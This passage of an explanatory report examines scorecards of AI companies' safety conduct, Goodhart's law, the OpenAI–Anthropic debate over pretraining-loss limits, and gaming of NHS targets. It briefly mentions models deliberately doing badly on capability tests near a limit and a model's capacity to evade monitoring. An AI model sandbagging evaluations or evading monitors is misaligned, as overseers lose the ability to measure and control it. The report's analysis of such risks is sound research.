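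The indicator for serious incidents is the only one that directly covers warnings between rivals, and reviewers received little evidence for it. Their sheet has the same paragraph for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, describing an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute called the details of the agreement's use "unclear". The new sheet adds that, according to a February 2026 Forum update, member firms have "successfully shared" such information, but it does not identify the firms or what they shared. For the three Chinese companies, the sheet lists only what Chinese law requires of them, so reviewers cannot use it to judge voluntary cooperation.

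### What the Institute cannot check

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several limits to its method. It cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume" that official reports are true. Companies control most of the evidence, so a company may get a low grade because it does little on safety or because it discloses little. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their models' weights, so the Index has no indicator for this. Safety culture is hard to observe, and benchmarks miss harms such as self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot. Giving each expert freedom to weigh the evidence also makes grades less consistent.

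Reviewers have to take much of the survey on trust. The questionnaire listed five emergency measures, including a drill within the past year, a round-the-clock duty roster and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Z.ai ticked all five, while OpenAI and Anthropic chose "Other" and supplied explanations or links. Z.ai may well have all five measures in place, but a reviewer has no way to check.

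Relying on companies' own disclosures can also penalise the candid ones. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models. It said the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The Institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate such risks before internal use. None of the other eight companies received that recommendation, though nobody knows whether they do any better. OpenAI still came first in Risk Assessment, so its candour can't have hurt it much, but a company that reads the recommendations closely could conclude that it is safer not to disclose.

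There are also clerical errors. In the published table of survey answers, OpenAI's column contains a reply about "3.1 Pro", a Google model, in the same words as Google DeepMind's own reply. Nothing suggests that this changed a grade, but it matters that companies can find and correct such mistakes when a difference of 0.02 separates two letter grades.

### Scoring promises: the safety framework study

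*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower subject in more detail. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They ignored the companies' other publications, partly because large companies publish more and would have gained an advantage.

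They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10%, a partial treatment 25%, and a thorough one with minor gaps 75%. Unlike the Institute, they fixed the weights in advance, and they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Readers can therefore identify the exact judgements they disagree with.

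A definite promise such as "we will pause development" scores higher than a vague one such as "we may consider pausing", because an outsider can tell whether a company has broken the first but not the second. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But Google DeepMind is well ahead in the Index, which also counts research, testing and conduct.

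Overall scores were low, with Anthropic first at 34%, OpenAI at 33%, a median of 18% and the Canadian company Cohere last at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. That figure helps a scorer separate what companies could do now from what nobody yet knows how to do. For risk governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the best-practice score was 75% against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying what others had already written.

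The method's weakness is that a company can raise its score by changing "may" to "will". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess only whether a commitment is present, not its quality or whether the company keeps it. A company could promise to act at a danger threshold but set the threshold too high to matter. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised.

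Firm commitments can carry legal risk, though. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A promise that a regulator can enforce is better evidence than a press release, but the risk of fines gives even companies acting in good faith a reason to be vague.

SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed. It had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Readers can check the published reasoning for favouritism, but a scorer that advises the companies it scores will always be suspected of it. Even without favouritism, a company advised by its scorer will probably learn to write what the scorer looks for.

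### Scoring reported conduct: the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The team did not use press reports or leaks.

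OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic met 24 (80%), and Apple met 4. The average score across the 16 companies was 53%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, though some of those 11 may have had excellent security that they preferred not to describe.

Yes-or-no questions still leave plenty of room for judgement. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, about 76%, where random answers would have matched about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. That is about seven disagreements per company, while a single indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the order of these top two, but strong evidence that both rank above Apple.

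The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged about 74%, against about 40% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap is built into the scoring. Companies earn credit on one indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and the seven that met it did so largely through membership of the Forum. If all six members were among them, leaving out this indicator would narrow the gap by only about two percentage points. The rest most likely comes from differences in size and type of business. The Forum's members build leading models and have staff to document them, while several of the others mainly build products on top of such models or supply data or chips. The gap therefore does not show that membership makes companies keep their promises, or that a scorer could use membership as a sign of good conduct.

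In the same group of indicators, Wang and colleagues also checked whether each company had joined any forum for sharing information. All 16 had, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, so the indicator did not distinguish between them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that gave its testers direct access to their models. Each indicator was worth one point, although giving testers access is a bigger commitment than joining a large consortium.

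Fourteen companies also got full credit for marking AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that generate them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnership with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. That made their scoring consistent, but a company could earn the point with one visible programme whatever else it did.

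### Conduct or paperwork?

| | AI Safety Index | Safety framework study | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | 9 companies, 37 indicators | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | 16 companies, 30 indicators |
| Evidence | Public documents, news, benchmarks, survey | The framework alone | The company's own public documents |
| Who sets the weights | Each reviewer, within a domain | The researchers, in advance | Every indicator counts the same |
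| Top two | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Mainly measures | A mixture | Promises | Conduct, as the company reports it |

The framework study deliberately scores paperwork. The White House study tries to score conduct, but it covers only conduct that a company has written up. Of the three, the Index contains the most evidence that companies did not write themselves. Its reviewers saw results from independent benchmarks and marked xAI down over reports that users had generated sexual images of minors with its model Grok. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

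This outside evidence mostly covers harm to users and the treatment of staff. Outsiders seldom see how companies deal with each other, so the Index assesses cooperation from signatures, memberships and companies' own accounts, much as the White House study did.

The agreement between the scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources and a mistake in one could easily spread to the others. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. The institute also used material from AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman began in 2024 as an unfunded personal project. Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies should take to prevent catastrophes and scored companies on whether they took them. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta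 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. It was last updated in September 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest, but the Index's Existential Safety domain still includes its tracking of companies' safety research.

### First place and "not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, four months after the Index put Anthropic first, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, led the effort and published the statement the day before Anthropic offered its shares to the public. *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nobel laureates and, as *‘Not a safe AI company’* noted (Constantin, 2026), the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos, who is not an ally of safety campaigners. Max Tegmark, the founder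 and chair of the Future of Life Institute, also signed.

Tegmark signed the statement even though his institute's Index ranks Anthropic above every rival. The two judgements are consistent, because Anthropic could be the most careful of the leading developers and still not be careful enough. The Index compares nine companies, and one of them has to come first even if all nine are dangerous. The statement measures one company against a standard of safety and against what the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls its "public 'safety' branding". It does not claim that any rival is safer, and its preamble includes the accusation that the rivals have joined in the same race.

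The Index's reviewers say nearly the same thing. They gave Anthropic a D+ for Existential Safety, and several described it and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of "an irreversible loss of control". One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers had also already accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, as the statement does. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause, alone if necessary, with a recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

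All this barely shows in the headline grade because the total is an average. Even a zero for Existential Safety would have left Anthropic with about 2.4, still a C+ and in first place. Good marks for transparency and governance make up for poor ones on the danger that the signatories care about most. People who think that loss of control outweighs everything else will find this average irrelevant, though it may seem reasonable to someone who wants to know which company a hospital should buy from.

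The two judgements do conflict on Anthropic's policy work. The reviewers called its engagement "generally positive". It had publicly endorsed SB 53 in California and a similar bill in Illinois, and it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. The statement accuses it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Both sides are looking at much the same public record, so more disclosure would not settle the question. The answer depends on Anthropic's motives and on whether the laws it supports would burden smaller rivals more than itself, so a scorer who gives points for supporting regulation is taking a side in this dispute.

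## How a score stops measuring what it was meant to measure

A company can raise its mark in the safety framework study by changing "may" to "will" in its written policy. As long as nobody acts on the mark, the company gains little from the change, so firm wording is probably a fair sign that the company means it. Once customers and investors use the marks to choose between companies, every company has a reason to write "will", and readers can no longer tell from the wording which companies mean it. Economists and social scientists described this effect decades before anyone graded AI companies.

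### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the original remark in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The Bank had relied on a steady relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but that relationship broke down in the early 1970s, when the Bank tried to use it to guide policy. Goodhart concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes in a discussion of AI agents.

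In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a number such as a test score or crime figure to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it should monitor. Goodhart had described only the loss of a useful relationship, and Campbell added that the activity itself can get worse. For example, a school might teach less well because inspectors judge it by its test results.

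The most commonly quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, and her example was the upper second, a good but common class of degree. Once everyone expects students to get one, it is a poor way to tell them apart.

The three versions also differ in strength. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, but Strathern allowed no exceptions, and her version is false if taken literally. The driving test is a target for every learner, yet it is still a decent measure of whether people can drive, because the easiest way to pass is to practise driving. A scorer can therefore hope to find indicators that firms can raise only by cooperating, though Campbell's version is a reason to expect this to get harder as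 the score gains influence.

### Four ways for a score and its target to come apart

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) splits the effect into four mechanisms. In each, someone uses a proxy, such as a score, in place of a goal, such as cooperation.

The regressional mechanism operates even if firms don't react to the score. Every score partly reflects luck, such as a generous reviewer or a helpful document that the scorer's staff happened to find. The firms at the top of a table tend to be both good and lucky, so their true quality is usually somewhat lower than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest player is rarely the best.

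A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a score is the sum of a firm's true quality and some random noise, that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the noise has nothing to do with quality and averages zero. If *s* is a firm's score and we measure both scores and quality from the average, then:

expected quality = *s* × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

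Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures spread. If average quality is 50 and the standard deviation is 10 for quality and 5 for noise, the variances are 100 and 25, and the multiplier is 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8. A firm that scores 70 is 20 points above average, so its expected quality is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points above average, or 66. If noise has the same standard deviation as quality, the multiplier falls to 0.5 and the firm's expected quality to 60.

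This matters most when some firms are harder to assess than others. Suppose firm A publishes little, so its score of 70 has the larger amount of noise, while firm B's score of 64 has the smaller amount. A's expected quality is 60 and B's is 50 + 0.8 × 14 = 61.2, so B is probably the better firm even though A ranks higher.

The formula also helps explain Strathern's example of degrees. Suppose a score works and the weaker firms catch up, so that the standard deviation of quality falls from 10 to 5 while that of the noise stays at 5. The multiplier then drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The score has become a worse guide to the differences between firms because the firms have all become good, so this is not really a failure.

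*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional mechanism the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" In practice, this means pulling each score towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are. The scorer can estimate the noise by having two people score every firm separately, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

But that correction assumes the noise follows a bell curve, in which very large errors almost never happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm from pursuing a measure depends critically on how common large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far doesn't help the goal, and strong when doing so harms the goal.

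A small change to the example shows why. Suppose the noise stays at 5, but 2% of firms gain a further 40 points through a serious mistake or a successful fake, on a scale with no upper limit. A firm that scores 75 then has an expected quality of about 67. A firm that scores 95 has an expected quality of only about 55, because nearly all scores that high come from the 2%. A customer who chose the firm with 95 should therefore expect lower quality than one who chose the firm with 75.

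In the extremal mechanism, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of values but not outside it. Firms that send their rivals 10 incident reports a year may well be more open than firms that send none. But a firm that sends 300 isn't necessarily thirty times as open, and the firm in the earlier example that sent 300 had buried 3 useful warnings under trivia. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation (estimating between known points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). It rates this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sharp and come with little warning. If a scorer tests an indicator on last year's conduct, before anyone was trying to raise it, the test covers only the ordinary range.

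The causal mechanism appears when a proxy and a goal are correlated but neither causes the other. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, acting on the proxy may then fail to affect the goal. Members of the Frontier Model Forum did better than other companies on the White House commitments, probably because of their size and type of business rather than their membership. If a scorer gave points for membership and ten small companies joined, their scores would rise without any change in their conduct.

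Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with aims of their own who knows about the measure. An adversary in this sense is any firm that would rather have a good score than do the work, even if it isn't hostile. Such a firm can exploit the other three mechanisms on purpose. It can find a noisy indicator and apply for reassessment until it gets lucky, push a count to an extreme, or join whatever the best firms have joined. An indicator that has predicted cooperation well for years can therefore fail in the first year that a good score is worth money.

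### Why a stronger reward can lower safety

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives a precise economic version of Campbell's second point, that a measure can damage the activity itself. It studies an employer who wants several kinds of work from one person but can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measured work gives the worker a reason to spend less time on the rest, because that time could be spent earning the reward.

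Suppose an AI company's safety engineers can help its rivals in two ways. They can write incident reports, which a scorer counts, or they can help the rivals' engineers fix flaws in private calls, which nobody counts. On either task, the first engineer adds 29.5 units of safety, the second adds 28.5, and each further engineer adds 1 less than the one before. The company gains 1 for every unit, since a rival's accident would hurt it too. It loses 0.5 when it moves the first engineer off product work, 1.5 when it moves the second, and 1 more for each further engineer than for the one before. The scorer gives the company a fixed reward for each engineer who writes reports, and the company chooses whatever leaves it best off.

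| Reward per report writer | Engineers writing reports | Engineers helping privately | Total engineers | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 500 |
| 12 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 540 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 450 |

A moderate reward raises total safety. The company puts 4 more engineers on safety, and the gain from reporting outweighs the loss of private help. With a reward of 30, the company assigns 50% more engineers to safety than it did with no reward, and reporting triples. Every report is true and every report writer adds something to safety, but total safety is 10% lower than with no reward. The thirtieth report writer adds only 0.5 to safety but earns the company 30.5, while the first engineer to give private help would have earned it 29.5.

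Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, the best reward for the measurable part may be small or even zero. In this example the best reward is 12. They also assumed that workers dislike risk, which is another reason to keep rewards weak when the measure is noisy.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same people. If the company could get any number of engineers at a flat cost of 20 each, a reward of 12 would raise the report writers from 10 to 22, leave all 10 private helpers in place, and lift total safety to 668. Companies can add some safety staff by moving people from other work, as Anthropic did when it moved staff to alignment from other teams. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, and each further transfer from product work presumably costs a company more than the last. The danger also shrinks if one task helps the other,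 for instance if engineers learn from private calls what a useful report should contain.

George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that a score can misdirect effort even within a single task. A measure can rise and fall with the goal on average and still reward the wrong work, if an extra hour adds most to the score in circumstances where it adds less to the goal. Suppose a company finds equal numbers of simple and subtle flaws. An hour on a simple flaw adds 3 points to its score and 1 unit of safety, while an hour on a subtle flaw adds 1 point and 3 units. The measure looks fair because an hour adds an average of 2 points and 2 units across the two kinds, but the company earns more points for the work that adds less safety.

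But unlike the scorer, the company knows which kind of flaw it is working on. If it divides 4 hours in proportion to the points on offer, it spends 3 on simple flaws and 1 on subtle ones, which yields 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 units of safety. That is 40% less than if the points matched the safety produced, when it would spend 1 hour on simple flaws and 3 on subtle ones, for 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 units. Baker advised using weaker rewards when the measure is more distorted.

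AI developers face a similar problem when they train models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

### Effort distortion, gaming and fraud

The company that moved all its engineers to reporting engaged in effort distortion, which means shifting real work from unscored tasks to scored ones. This is not cheating. Gaming goes further, because the act that raises the score does nothing for the target quality. A company that splits one flaw into ten reports has gamed the count, even if all ten are accurate. Fraud means deliberately telling the scorer something false, such as reporting a repair that nobody made, or deliberately hiding something the scorer asked for.

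These differences determine what an inspector could find. Someone who compares a company's statements with its records will catch the invented repair. The ten reports each describe a real flaw, so they will pass unless a reader notices that it is the same flaw. With effort distortion, nothing in the files is wrong. The private help has stopped, but it never left records, so the files can't show that it is missing.

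Effort distortion and gaming also differ in who is to blame. The scorer is largely responsible for effort distortion, since the company did what the score rewarded. Treating it as cheating would be unfair and would give companies less reason to admit how they divide their staff's time. With gaming, the company usually knows it is exploiting a rule, though an eager employee may have misread what the scorer wanted.

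Some acts are hard to classify. In the earlier example, a company announces a "delay" to a training run that was already late. It has gamed the score if it states only the new date, but has committed fraud if it also claims that the run would otherwise have started on time. Public scorecards in medicine and education have produced all three kinds of behaviour, often in the same institution.

### OpenAI's proposal: limits based on pretraining loss

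In November 2026 AI companies began to argue over a measure of their own. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, or by perplexity, the same quantity on another scale. Developers would also agree on common limits, based partly on this measure, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

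A model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers score these predictions. They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for each token in the test text, and average the results. The average is the loss, and perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. The loss is about 0.92 and the perplexity about 2.5, the same uncertainty as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens.

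A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on loss is a minimum. A company complies by not training a model whose loss falls below the agreed figure.

OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Perplexity therefore fell by roughly 2% a year in the first period and roughly 14% a year in the second.

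There is a good case for using loss as the measure. Pachocki argues that the many techniques developers apply to a model mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so a limit on pretraining would act near the source of that intelligence. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also stayed usable while models outgrew many benchmarks. Loss is also a definite number, so it leaves less to argue about than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

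Computing power, the obvious alternative, is a seriously flawed limit because better methods get more out of the same hardware. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A limit at that level would not have applied to them. Loss would at least reflect better pretraining methods.

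Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that he named himself. Labs' figures are hard to compare, loss has no direct link to tests that a developer could act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

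### Kaplan's three objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and described loss as "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

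The first is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their results on Anthropic's own index of general ability. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability index |
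|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose the companies had agreed on a floor of 0.89 on loss. GPT-4.5 would have fallen below it, while o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index, would have been acceptable. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 22 points.

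This is the causal mechanism. Better pretraining makes models more capable, but so does reinforcement learning, which can continue even if pretraining is held fixed. OpenAI's figures support Kaplan here. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. Loss would have been a poor guide to capability in that period, but it may be a better one now because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

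The regressional mechanism widens the gap. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. If they had been candidates for a single release, Anthropic would have chosen the one that scored 140, nearly 6 points above their average. Companies that are not allowed to lower their loss will release the most capable model they can make at that loss, so released models will tend to be stronger than their loss suggests. There is also ordinary noise. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of test code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of its curve might be an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts this.

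A limit would also apply to models that don't exist yet, which raises the extremal problem. Developers can match past losses to past abilities, but they would have to extrapolate to predict what abilities another 0.1 fall in loss would bring. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can manipulate the figure. According to 凤凰网, he thinks changes to the training method could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, which would let a company avoid the limit with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model could be capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

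A version that is harder to spot would use code indentation, which programmers can write with tabs or spaces. Suppose tabs make up 1% of the tokens in the test code, and a company trains its model always to use spaces, so the probability it gives to each tab falls from 0.5 to one in a million. Each tab then adds 13.8 to the total loss instead of 0.7, and the average loss rises by about 0.13. That is equal to most of a year's progress at the 2026 pace, though the model writes code as well as before.

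Some changes would be hard to classify. Loss is averaged per token, and developers decide how to divide text into tokens. If the surprise over a whole passage adds up to 90, a model that reads it as 100 tokens has a loss of 0.9, while one that reads it as 80 longer tokens has a loss of 1.125. A company might have excellent technical reasons to use longer tokens. Larsen and colleagues say it may be unclear whether such changes, or new training objectives, count as gaming. They suggest that competent auditors could read the training code and briefly retrain a model to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. Publishing a false loss would be fraud, which would be easier to define than gaming but not necessarily easier to detect.

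The third objection is about effort distortion. If only pretraining is limited, companies will put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. As in the example of the engineers, work can shift without anyone lying, but here a limit moves it away from the measured task, rather than a reward drawing it in. Kaplan's evidence comes from his own company. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and flawed environments appear to have contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网.

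Whether this would make the limit harmful depends on how well reinforcement learning can substitute for pretraining and how much more dangerous its gains are, and nobody has measured either. Suppose a company planned to gain 10 points of ability from pretraining, at 1 unit of risk per point, and 10 from reinforcement learning, at 2 units per point. The total risk is 30. A limit stops the pretraining gains, so the company shifts its effort and gets 16 points from reinforcement learning instead. Progress has slowed from 20 points to 16, but the risk has risen to 32. If the company could manage only 14 points, the risk would fall to 28.

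Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still favour a limit, provided that a reasonable third party oversees it. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so they would keep the limit on pretraining and add limits on later training. They expect that people would notice gross manipulation and improve the rules. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they aren't yet allowed to use. These methods could leak or be stolen, and if the limit lapsed, a company could apply them all at once and return to nearly the old trend.

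The two companies disagree less than the word "objections" implies. Neither wants loss to be the only measure, and Kaplan proposes tracking it alongside three others: a model's overall ability after training, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would fill the largest gap, but they are also open to Goodhart effects. A company near a limit on overall ability could have its model do badly on the tests, and one near a limit on AI-assisted research could choose a method that gives a low estimate of the speed-up. Using several measures helps only to the extent that a company finds it harder to manipulate all of them at once.

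Whether a company publishes its loss figures is a safer indicator of cooperation than the loss itself. A scorer could credit both OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing, whatever their figures were, so neither would gain points by making its loss look higher or lower. OpenAI's disclosure gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", in Pachocki's words, and it is worth much more if rivals do the same. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their levels, as oaoage explains. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and a company's willingness to use one would be a better sign of cooperation than a curve drawn from its own data.

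## Public scorecards that distorted behaviour

No rule yet depends on an AI model's pretraining loss, so nobody knows how far companies would go to manipulate it. But hospitals, nursing homes, governments, banks and factories have for years faced scores that carry real consequences, and auditors and researchers have recorded how they responded. Some shifted honest effort towards whatever earned points and others altered the data, though most of the scores still did some good.

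### England's star ratings for hospitals and ambulances

From 2001 to 2005, each NHS trust in England (a local body that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances) received an annual rating of zero to three stars. The stars summarised about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets", mostly about waiting times, mattered most. Ambulance trusts joined in 2002. Their hardest key target was to reach 75% of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A trust that reached fewer than 65% in that time got no stars.

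Managers' careers depended on their hospital's star rating. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that six of the 12 hospitals that got no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives. In 2004 the *Sun* newspaper named the heads of nine zero-star hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" Three-star trusts got more freedom from central control.

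Reported performance improved quickly. Only 3 of 32 ambulance trusts met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, but 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites evidence that about a third of trusts had "corrected" response times so that late arrivals appeared to be on time. Trusts also decided which calls counted as category A, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

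Hospitals had a target of seeing accident and emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until staff could be sure of meeting the target once they came in. Others drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and classifying them as beds.

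The worst recorded harm may have involved no false figures. Eye clinics in Bristol met the target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, the health regulator at the time, found the altered ambulance times at one service, and the Commission's analysts then examined data for the whole country. Normally the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. The analysts fitted a line to the calls that took between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict how many should have taken between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and far fewer calls than predicted just after it.

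But nobody audited the data systematically. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and five of these cases had come to light only because outsiders applied pressure. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing the "audit hole" and note that a suspicious observer might think the government preferred not to look.

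The government dropped the star ratings after 2005 but kept the targets, and the cheating continued. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward at one trust, an audit found that 6 of 31 ambulance trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Control-room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls in 16 months, even though the Commission had earlier found the ambulance service to be one of the worst offenders and the service's leadership had changed at least twice since.

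Even so, the star ratings probably did make ambulances faster. The Commission estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's figures by at most 6%, compared with total gains of up to 20%. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without star ratings, but both still reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. Bevan and Hamblin had worked for the regulators that issued the ratings, so they had some interest in finding that they worked, but they are frank about the cheating.

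Carol Propper and Matt Sutton also found that hospital waits in England fell relative to Scotland, including short waits that the targets did not focus on (University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?*). OHE (2016) puts the improvement at a drop of six or seven percentage points in the share of patients waiting more than six months, and cites a follow-up study that found no harm to quality as measured by deaths and readmissions. That does not contradict the evidence that 25 people in Bristol lost their sight, because loss of sight does not show up in a national death rate.

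England has since returned to rankings, and NHS England now ranks 205 trusts every quarter on about 30 indicators. Thea Stein, who heads the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, objected in its *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that the tables leave out many clinical outcomes. After nine months of the tables, she wrote that they were "actively obscuring the picture" for patients, Patient Safety Learning reported. A Health Foundation analysis in November 2026 concluded that the tables should be simpler and more consistent, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026).

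### Heart surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

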